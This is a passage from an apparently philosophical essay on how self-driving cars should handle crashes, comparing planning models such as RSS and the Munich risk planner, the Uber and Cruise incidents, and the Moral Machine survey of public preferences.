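The verdicts on the rescue car are clear largely because these texts regulate collisions. The German ordinance, for example, has the car weigh risks to the people and things it detects around it. It would not detect five people beyond a rockslide, so it would have nothing to weigh against the risk to the person in front of it. The constraint against doing harm requires the same result, but the drafters could have reached it without any view about killing and letting die.

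An earlier United Nations rule, Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. Like the German ordinance, it requires a car to swerve only when the swerve is harmless. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, No 185, in June 2026. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

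Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, unlike German law, contains no special rule for unavoidable accidents. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reviewed the law and consulted the public on related questions, including whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement and whether developers should publish their ethics policies. The standard of a careful and competent driver works well for speeds and following distances, because there is plenty of human driving to compare against. It is much less helpful when a car must hit either one person or five, because careful drivers hardly ever face that choice and people disagree about what a competent one would do.

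## Two planning methods, one that forbids causing a second crash and one that adds up risk

Regulators have mostly left engineers to decide what a car does when every option could hurt someone. In practice, that decision is built into the motion planner, the software that keeps choosing the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Some published planners rely on rules about who would be to blame for a crash. Others estimate how much risk each path imposes on each person and choose the path with the lowest total risk. Both kinds are exact enough to check against Rockslide, the swerve case, and a case where someone else's vehicle is the danger.

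### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel owned, and they wanted a mathematical proof of safety because they doubted that test driving could ever show a car to be safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they wanted a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and a company would have to start again whenever it changed its planning software.

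No proof can rule out every accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it. Avoiding all such positions would mean "staying in the parking lot". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal, that the car should never be part of the cause of an accident. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their conduct could harm others, and tried to turn it into formulas.

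The simplest formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes that the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, may speed up at rate *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. If the rear car's speed is *v*₁ and the front car's is *v*₂, the safe distance is

*v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*,

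or zero if that comes out negative. For example, suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 40 metres.

If the gap is shorter than this, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must make a "proper response" by braking at rate *b* or harder once its reaction time ends. Similar formulas cover sideways gaps, junctions and pedestrians. Whoever fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars respond properly and stay within the assumed limits, no two of them will collide.

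A car can do harm without being to blame in this sense. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car runs the pedestrian over. It does harm on Foot's account, but it is not responsible under RSS. If the pedestrian steps out when the car still has room to stop, the car must brake even though its light is green. Responsibility under RSS depends on who broke the shared assumptions about how people behave on the road, and hardly at all on whether they acted or failed to act.

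The model also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one. In the formal version, this duty arises when another road user has failed to respond properly. The car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that would prevent the crash even if the other party carries on as before. But the manoeuvre is legal only if the car still responds properly to everybody else. So a car may leave its lane to miss a pedestrian if the next lane is empty, but not if that would cause a crash with a motorcyclist. The same applies if there are five pedestrians in the road, because the rule does not depend on the number of people at risk.

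The rule's ordinary-language wording seems to cover any accident the car could prevent, including one between other people. The formal version covers only the car's own collisions, because the model pairs the car with each other road user but never pairs those users with one another. The rule therefore does not require a car to block a skidding lorry, even if it could do so safely. RSS also assumes that the car's equipment works and leaves mechanical and software failures to other engineering standards, so it does not cover the purest version of the swerve case, in which the brakes fail.

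Other researchers have since developed RSS further. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to warn or brake for human drivers, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates it into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The bibliography of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, lists a software library and a variant that allows for uncertain perception. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users that such models should take into account. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions, though only for movement along the road, not sideways.

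These proofs show that the rules prevent crashes if everyone follows them, but not that avoiding blame is the right goal when somebody has already broken them. Goodall had already objected in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that not being liable is different from behaving ethically, and that a car should also protect people who are at fault. The rule about evasive manoeuvres partly answers this objection, since it requires the car to protect a careless pedestrian whenever it can do so safely.

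### A duty owed to each person separately

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) applies the duty of care more directly to dilemmas. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, co-wrote the paper. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he and his collaborators at Ford, whose policy is always to follow the law, wanted to know when a self-driving car might ethically break a traffic rule.

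Their basic principle is that the car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, the car may break the traffic code if necessary to avoid an imminent collision. They base this exception on the necessity defence in American law, which excuses some offences that prevent a greater harm. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The exception for self-driving cars is narrower and applies only when a collision is imminent, so a driverless ambulance could not use it to justify speeding to hospital, let alone running someone over on the way.

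To apply these principles, D'Amato and colleagues draw boundaries around the car, including one for passengers' comfort. The collision boundary lies at or just beyond the bodywork. The duty-of-care boundary is further out, at the smallest distance from other people that would be legally reasonable for the speed and conditions. Anyone who crosses the duty-of-care boundary, or is about to, becomes the "imminent hazard". The car then avoids that person as far as it can without bringing anyone else inside the boundary.

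Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car cannot stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. It would do the same if five people were in the road instead of one. D'Amato and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the car does not draw new people into a crash or calculate whose life is worth more. It also doesn't need to predict how badly each person would be hurt, which current systems cannot do reliably.

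The rule is stricter than a ban on causing a second crash, because it forbids the car to come too close to the oncoming vehicle even if the two would probably miss each other. A car could therefore hit five people to avoid a small risk of scraping one van. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the safe distance in RSS is longer than the law requires, and that a boundary drawn too far out can leave the car with no permissible way to escape.

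A more basic difficulty is that a person can become the imminent hazard because the car has failed. If its brakes fail while five people are lawfully crossing ahead, they are the hazard, and the car may not turn towards a motorcyclist to avoid them. But the car also owes each of the five a duty of care and is about to breach it, so unlike the five in Rockslide, they are not merely people who need help.

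D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's 1985 article, in which she endorses Ronald Dworkin's remark that rights trump utility. But Thomson still thought then that the bystander was permitted to turn the trolley, so the article is an odd one to cite in support of keeping the car on course. Their rule is probably better defended on practical grounds, because it requires far fewer predictions than a rule that minimises deaths, and a court could tell whether the car had followed it. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes proposes making the duty of care the main safety goal for the whole design of a car, not only for emergencies.

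### The Munich planner

The idea of adding up risk is just as old in this field. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considered a car on a two-lane bridge facing a bus that has veered into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which might avoid a crash but will probably cause a worse one. Goodall suggested calculating the expected harm of each path by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. However, Goodall thought that a car that simply minimised expected harm would ignore individual rights.

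Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a fuller version at the Technical University of Munich. At each time step, their planner generates many possible trajectories, or paths with speeds attached. For every trajectory, it gives each road user a risk

*R* = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other people will go, and *p* follows from the uncertainty in its predictions. The harm is

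*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂)).

Here Δ*v* is the sudden change in speed that the person or vehicle would undergo. It depends on both parties' masses and speeds and on the angle of impact. The number *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The formula does not include age or sex. Since *p* and *H* change along a trajectory, the planner uses the highest value of their product.

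The planner then works out a risk cost for each trajectory,

*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*S*,

in which the *w*s are adjustable weights and the other letters stand for ethical principles:

- *B*, the Bayes term, is the average of everyone's risks. For a fixed group of people, minimising it minimises the total.
- *E*, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all pairs.
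- *M*, the maximin term, is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1. Because harm never exceeds 1, a higher power makes this term smaller.
- *S*, the responsibility term, is the sum of *r* × *R* over all road users, where *r* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that measures how far a person is responsible for the danger.

Subtracting *S* makes the risks of responsible people count for less. Breaking a traffic rule raises *r*, and so does approaching another vehicle from behind. Drivers of motor vehicles always have a small *r* because their vehicles are dangerous. This resembles Kauppinen's theory of liability, in a form that a computer can use. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that nobody's safety ever counts for nothing. (The formula as printed needs a correction, because *B* is an average and *S* is a total. Unless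 *S* is also divided by the number of people, the planner could gain by endangering someone responsible.)

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If any trajectories have no predicted collisions and stay below that maximum, the planner chooses among them, also considering travel time and comfort. For example, it may stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too risky. If no trajectory qualifies, it ignores time and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the maximum or recommend weights. They think society should decide both.

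The equality term can lead the planner to choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose two people have risks of 5 and 20 per cent on one trajectory and 20 per cent each on another, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. With equal weights, and leaving out *M* and *S*, the cost is 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.275 on the first trajectory and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 on the second, so the planner would choose the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A lower weight on *E* would avoid the problem in this example, but choosing that weight needs a moral argument.

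Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each produced, the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners.

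The planner shifted risk away from vulnerable people, but the test did not show that it would save more of them. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. They gave all the principles equal weight. In February 2023, the university's news service reported that the team planned to test the software on roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

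In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that such planners estimate risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may track that driver well, but the driver doesn't know where the car is going. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate each risk twice, once from each party's point of view. They also say the Munich planner ignores differences in severity, which seems unfair because its harm formula distinguishes cyclists from people in vehicles.

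In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a car that minimised its own risk with one that minimised the average of its own risk and other people's. The second car accepted about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk to itself and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic car did worst overall, because it endangered itself greatly without consistently making others much safer. These results concern ordinary turning and merging, where a little caution by one car can help everyone. They give little guidance on cases where protecting five people means endangering a sixth.

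Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a 2023 reply to the Munich planner by Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, who objected that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. This is a fair worry, because a weighted sum always produces an answer, even when its parts come from incompatible theories. The sum also has no term for the difference between doing and allowing harm, so the planner treats staying in lane like any other trajectory rather than as the default action.

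### An example with numbers

Suppose a van skids towards five people at a bus stop, and each has a 10 per cent risk of dying. An empty self-driving car could protect them by driving into the van's path, but the impact could throw the van towards a cyclist, who would have a 30 per cent risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the car does nothing and 0.3 if it blocks the van. Simply adding up the risks therefore favours blocking the van.

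Let *k* be the extra weight that a moderate deontologist gives to harm the car does, like *m* in the earlier rule for killing and letting die. The cyclist's risk comes from the car's manoeuvre, so it counts as 0.3*k*. The risk to the five comes from the van and still counts as 0.5. The car should stand by if

0.3*k* > 0.5, or *k* > 5/3.

Even a weak constraint is enough to stop the car here. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five must set *k* above 5/3, because Rockslide requires a *k* of at least 5.

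Now suppose there is no van and the car's own brakes have failed. The five ahead each have a 10 per cent risk of dying, and turning would instead give the cyclist a 30 per cent risk. The car does the harm either way, so the comparison is between 0.5*k* and 0.3*k*. The weight cancels, so the car should turn whatever *k* is. The people and the risks are the same as before, but changing the source of the danger reverses the verdict for anyone with a *k* above 5/3.

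American law makes a similar distinction. Goodall (2014) explains in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* that under common law a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who caused the danger may have one. He describes an automated car waiting for a pedestrian to cross while a distracted driver approaches from behind. If the car moves into the next lane to avoid being hit, the driver may hit the pedestrian. On most accounts, the car would be allowing harm even though it moves, because the barrier it removes is its own. A planner that applied *k* whenever the car moved would get this case wrong.

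Applying *k* correctly therefore requires some record of how the danger arose. The Munich planner starts afresh from the current situation at every time step, and different histories could lead to the same situation. RSS comes closer because it records when a situation became dangerous and who then failed to respond properly. But that record concerns fault, and a car whose brakes fail through nobody's fault would still do harm.

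The published planners do not use *k*, and none would block the van. RSS and the duty-of-care rules contain no duty to prevent other people's collisions. Tolksdorf and colleagues explicitly assume that the car's motion does not affect the risk between other road users, which is false whenever the car could get between them. The Munich planner also calculates risk only from the car's own collisions, so blocking the van would add the cyclist's risk to the total and remove nothing from it. The planner would not block the van even with all the weight on minimising risk. A car with this software would behave as if it followed a constraint against doing harm, but only because the software does not take the five people into account.

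When the brakes fail, all the risks come from the car, so the Munich planner does count them. If every collision would be fatal, *M* is the same on both paths, and only *B* and *E* matter. With equal weights, the total is 0.083 + 0.033 = 0.117 (after rounding) for staying on course and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 for turning. The planner chooses the lower total and stays on course, although this leads to more expected deaths, because the risk is spread more equally when five people each face 10 per cent than when one person faces 30 per cent. It would turn only if *E* had less than half the weight of *B*.

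| Design | Rockslide | The van skids towards the five | The car's own brakes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Stop | Stand by | Not covered |
| D'Amato and colleagues | Stop | Stand by | Stay on course |
| Geisslinger and colleagues, equal weights | Stop | Stand by | Stay on course |
| Sum that includes everyone, with harm done weighted by *k* | Stop if *k* is above 5 | Stand by if *k* is above 5/3 | Turn |

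The weighted sum is also flawed, because its answer can depend on small differences in risk. With a *k* of 2 and a 10 per cent risk to each of the five, the car stands by, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If each of the five actually had a 13 per cent risk, the car should block the van, because 0.65 is more than 0.6. No present system can estimate the chance of death in a skid that accurately. A designer could reasonably prefer a rule that does not depend on such small differences, even if it sometimes gives a worse answer.

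### Why constraints are hard to state under risk

An absolutist would object to using *k* at all, because they think a rule against killing should not be weighed against other considerations. But a driver rarely knows that a manoeuvre will kill someone, and a ban on any chance of killing would rule out driving. Goodall points out that a car that followed a ban on harm literally might never leave the driveway. It might also fail to brake suddenly to avoid a crash, since that could give its passengers whiplash.

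The natural solution is a cut-off that forbids manoeuvres with more than, say, a 1 per cent chance of killing someone and ignores smaller risks. RSS does not mention probabilities, but it has a hidden cut-off of this kind because it assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than *B*. Cars sometimes do, and then the proof fails. If engineers allowed for unlimited braking, the safe distance of 40 metres in the earlier example would grow to about 65, as though the car in front were already standing still. The duty not to kill does not determine the value of *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose it, because a high value makes driving safer and a low one keeps traffic moving.

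Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that cut-offs have a worse problem than arbitrariness. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolutist might allow this if the skier is trying to kill the ten, but not if the skier is innocent, and you can't be sure which is true. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, you would almost never be allowed to defend anyone. So suppose the rule allows you to shoot when the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent.

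Suppose two skiers on separate slopes threaten separate groups, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. That is below the cut-off, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8 per cent, which is above the cut-off. The rule therefore appears to permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both.

The same thing happens with a fleet of cars, where, as Francis and Karhu pointed out, tiny risks can add up to near-certain victims. A company gets permission if it asks about each manoeuvre separately, but not if it asks about the whole year's driving.

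Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that deontologists should not add up the risks to different people in this way, because a constraint protects each person separately. If the risk of wronging each skier is low enough to justify shooting that skier, neither has an extra complaint just because you also shoot the other. This reply fits well with the duty-of-care approach, which also considers each person separately. It helps less when the same person bears the risk repeatedly. Somebody who crosses a busy road every day may face a million small risks, each below the cut-off, that add up to a high risk overall.

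Yoaav Isaacs suggested in 2014 that constraints should depend on what the agent knows rather than on a numerical probability. On this view, an agent may not do something it knows will kill an innocent person, and other rules cover killings that are only probable. This explains why running over the person in Rockslide is clearly forbidden and driving to work is not. However, it doesn't help much with the cyclist, who has a high risk of death but will probably survive. It is also hard to apply to designers, who can know that their cars will kill someone without knowing that any particular manoeuvre will.

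A cut-off also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. In the brake-failure example, the car can impose a 10 per cent risk on each of five people or a 30 per cent risk on one. If the limit is 1 per cent, the rule forbids both options and does not rank them, but the car will still do one or the other. In such cases, D'Amato and colleagues have the car brake and steer as well as it can without endangering anyone new, while Geisslinger and colleagues have the planner minimise its risk cost. Each design therefore needs a further principle, with its own defence, for the emergencies in which people most want an answer.

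It may be better to use more than one rule. Goodall cites Sven Ove Hansson's observation that radiation protection combines a requirement to reduce total exposure with a limit on the dose any individual may receive. Engineers could likewise let a car minimise weighted risk as long as no one's risk exceeds a limit. If every option exceeds the limit, the car could rank them by how far they exceed it. A limit on each manoeuvre would still not account for the risk that builds up for someone who crosses the same road every day. A car can hardly track the total risk it has imposed on each pedestrian, but a regulator could estimate how much a whole fleet imposes on the people who live along a particular route.

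## Real incidents of harm by moving and harm by standing still

Self-driving cars have killed and injured people on public roads. In the best-documented cases, the outcome depended largely on a default action that engineers had chosen long before, usually for an ordinary reason such as avoiding needless braking or keeping traffic moving.

### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a video on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before impact.

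The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h). The software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

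For the next second, the software withheld emergency braking by design, a feature Uber called "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. If the danger remained, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

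So the default action was to carry on, and Uber chose that default because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a drifting plastic bag may injure its passengers or be hit from behind. But a car that waits to be sure will sometimes hit somebody. As long as sensors are imperfect, reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *M* the expected harm of not braking for a real one, and *F* the expected harm of braking for nothing. Braking at once is better if

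*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If failing to brake for a real person is 99 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the hazard is more than 1 per cent likely to be real. Many of its emergency stops would then be needless. A company might find that hard to accept, because passengers notice every needless stop but are almost never in a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. Waiting can be worthwhile if it makes it much clearer how likely the hazard is to be real, but at that speed the car travels about 19 metres each second.

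The constraint against doing harm gives no reason to wait and is, if anything, a reason to brake, since a car that fails to brake runs the pedestrian over. Needless braking can also do harm if another car hits the braking car from behind, but the driver of that car has often been following too closely.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. That design is hard to defend because it treats hitting someone at 39 mph as no worse than hitting them at 20 mph.

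Removing the delay alone would probably have achieved little. The car's braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit and had only 1.2. A rough calculation, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the maximum rate of increase to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, which pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

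The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had it switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the delay and let its own software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

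The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But Uber's default action relied on a person watching a machine that rarely failed, and the NTSB noted that people are consistently bad at this.

### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

A car with no driver also needs a default action for when it can't continue its journey. Engineers and regulators call the state it should then reach a minimal risk condition. A 2018 Arizona executive order describes this as a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, that the car reaches after its driving system fails. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns that the name is misleading, because the industry's definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the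 option with the least risk.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, had several ways of stopping its cars. A car with a moderate fault would pull over. A car with a more serious fault would slow down while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions, and one that had lost its main driving functions would stop quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and a move to the outermost lane. Pulling over is often sensible because other vehicles may hit a car stopped in traffic.

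On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the woman at 18.6 mph. It ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

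The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car stopped again only because the woman's trapped body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

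The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had called for braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman adds that the car had accelerated while she was crossing its lane a few seconds earlier, and that its software did not predict the Nissan would hit her, although it was tracking both.

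The dragging was plainly a case of doing harm, since it would not have happened if the car had stayed still. It was also a little like driving on in Rockslide, because the car moved with a person underneath it to get out of other people's way. But the car had no one to rescue, and nobody had decided that she should be hurt to keep the road clear. Because nobody intended the harm, Woollard's account of doing harm through an object fits the case better than Quinn's.

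Standing still was also harmful, because the car had come to rest with a tyre on the woman's leg. This resembles Bennett's case of the person sitting on someone's chest. The rescuers still asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place until they could free her. Moving a car is dangerous when its software can't detect a person underneath. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote help after a collision. A few seconds might have been enough here, since the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging her.

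Liedtke (2024) of the Associated Press reported that the crash left the woman critically injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce. These consequences came in large part from how the company described the crash. Its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior managers knew it had moved again. Cruise also admitted giving the federal road-safety regulator a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

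Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars so quick to pull over because people had criticised them for blocking the road. Less than two months before the crash, a long line of stationary Cruise robotaxis had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. The link is conjectural but plausible. If Koopman is right, Cruise's attempt to reduce the harm its cars did by standing still made them more likely to do harm by moving.

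### Robotaxis in the way

The most serious allegation about a stationary robotaxi also concerns Cruise. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that two of the company's cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a person who had been hit by a vehicle and later died. Cruise denied this, saying that one car had soon driven off and that the other had left room on its right, where another ambulance had passed. It is uncertain whether the cars caused any delay, and even less certain whether a delay affected the patient's chances of survival.

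If a robotaxi did hold up an ambulance for so long that a patient died as a result, it would have done more than allow the death. Unlike the car that stops in Rockslide, it would have obstructed help that was already on its way, much like someone who hacked into the ambulance and made it stop. The robotaxi would also have driven to the spot where it blocked the ambulance, so its owner couldn't claim to be a mere bystander.

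Cautious cars can also block a road. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, got stuck at junctions. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Checking with a person is sensible for one car at one junction, but when a whole fleet uses the same rule, its cars may all get stuck on the same day. This is unlikely to happen with human drivers, because they each make their own mistakes.

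By the summer of 2026, robotaxis were blocking first responders often enough for regulators to step in. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licences and emergency response plans that followed such cases. Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that in July the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said it had found a pattern of interference by driverless cars and demanded a solution from the companies. The obstructed vehicles included fire engines and ambulances, according to Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026).

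California went further and decided to penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon reported in October (*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That limit is too long for a patient in cardiac arrest, who cannot wait even ten minutes. A much shorter limit would protect patients better, but it would also pressure companies to move cars before anyone had checked around and underneath them.

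A self-driving car can also move too readily when police are blocking the road. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a San Francisco video of a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Police usually hold traffic back because there is danger ahead. A car that stopped for every police vehicle would avoid this error but would block more roads. Letting firefighters and police officers move a robotaxi themselves would probably help more, because they can see what is under the car and who is waiting behind it.

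### Were any of these dilemmas?

None of these incidents was a known choice between one life and five. In Tempe, braking hard would have helped the woman and put nobody in particular at serious risk. In San Francisco, the robotaxi had no one to save by pulling over. A car blocking an ambulance usually only has to get out of the way.

A handful of incidents is weak evidence about very rare events, so these cases give only weak support to critics who think such dilemmas do not occur. The October 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Even if no choice between one life and five arose in that distance, the record would be consistent with a rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so at that rate they would face well over a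 million such choices annually. The true number must be far lower, but the driving record of one small fleet can't show that it is zero.

The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, and one was closer to the swerve case. An oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. If a cyclist had been there instead, the operator would have had to choose between endangering the people in the two vehicles and endangering the cyclist, who would otherwise have been safe.

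The incidents support a narrower criticism, which is that a car cannot apply a rule about one life and five if its software doesn't recognise a woman pushing a bicycle or a woman underneath the car. For cars like these, better detection would have prevented more harm than any rule about whom to hit.

But designers can face a choice between one and five even when no single car does. Suppose a policy of pulling over after minor collisions prevented five deaths across a fleet, because fewer drivers hit stationary robotaxis, but killed one person trapped under a car. This would not be a clear Rockslide-type dilemma, because the stationary cars would be part of the danger to the five. Designers might also be able to avoid the choice, if making cars wait a few seconds and check a camera underneath could save most of the six.

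## What people want machines to do in these dilemmas

Choices between one life and five are rare on the road, so researchers have studied public opinion by asking about imagined ones. In most experiments on cars, as in the swerve case, the car will kill somebody whatever it does. Most experiments on robots instead describe a danger that something else has created, and the robot must choose whether to intervene.

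### The Moral Machine

The largest of these experiments is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The visitor sees one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and clicks on the outcome they prefer.

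Each session had thirteen dilemmas. Two varied the number of characters, with the same characters on both sides plus one to four extra on one side. Ten set people against pets or compared groups that differed in age, sex, fitness or social status, and one was entirely random.

In every dilemma, the software also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing. The researchers could therefore compare how often visitors spared a group when staying on course would save it and when swerving would. The difference was only 0.06. Since the car must do one or the other, this means visitors had it stay on course about 53 per cent of the time and swerve about 47 per cent.

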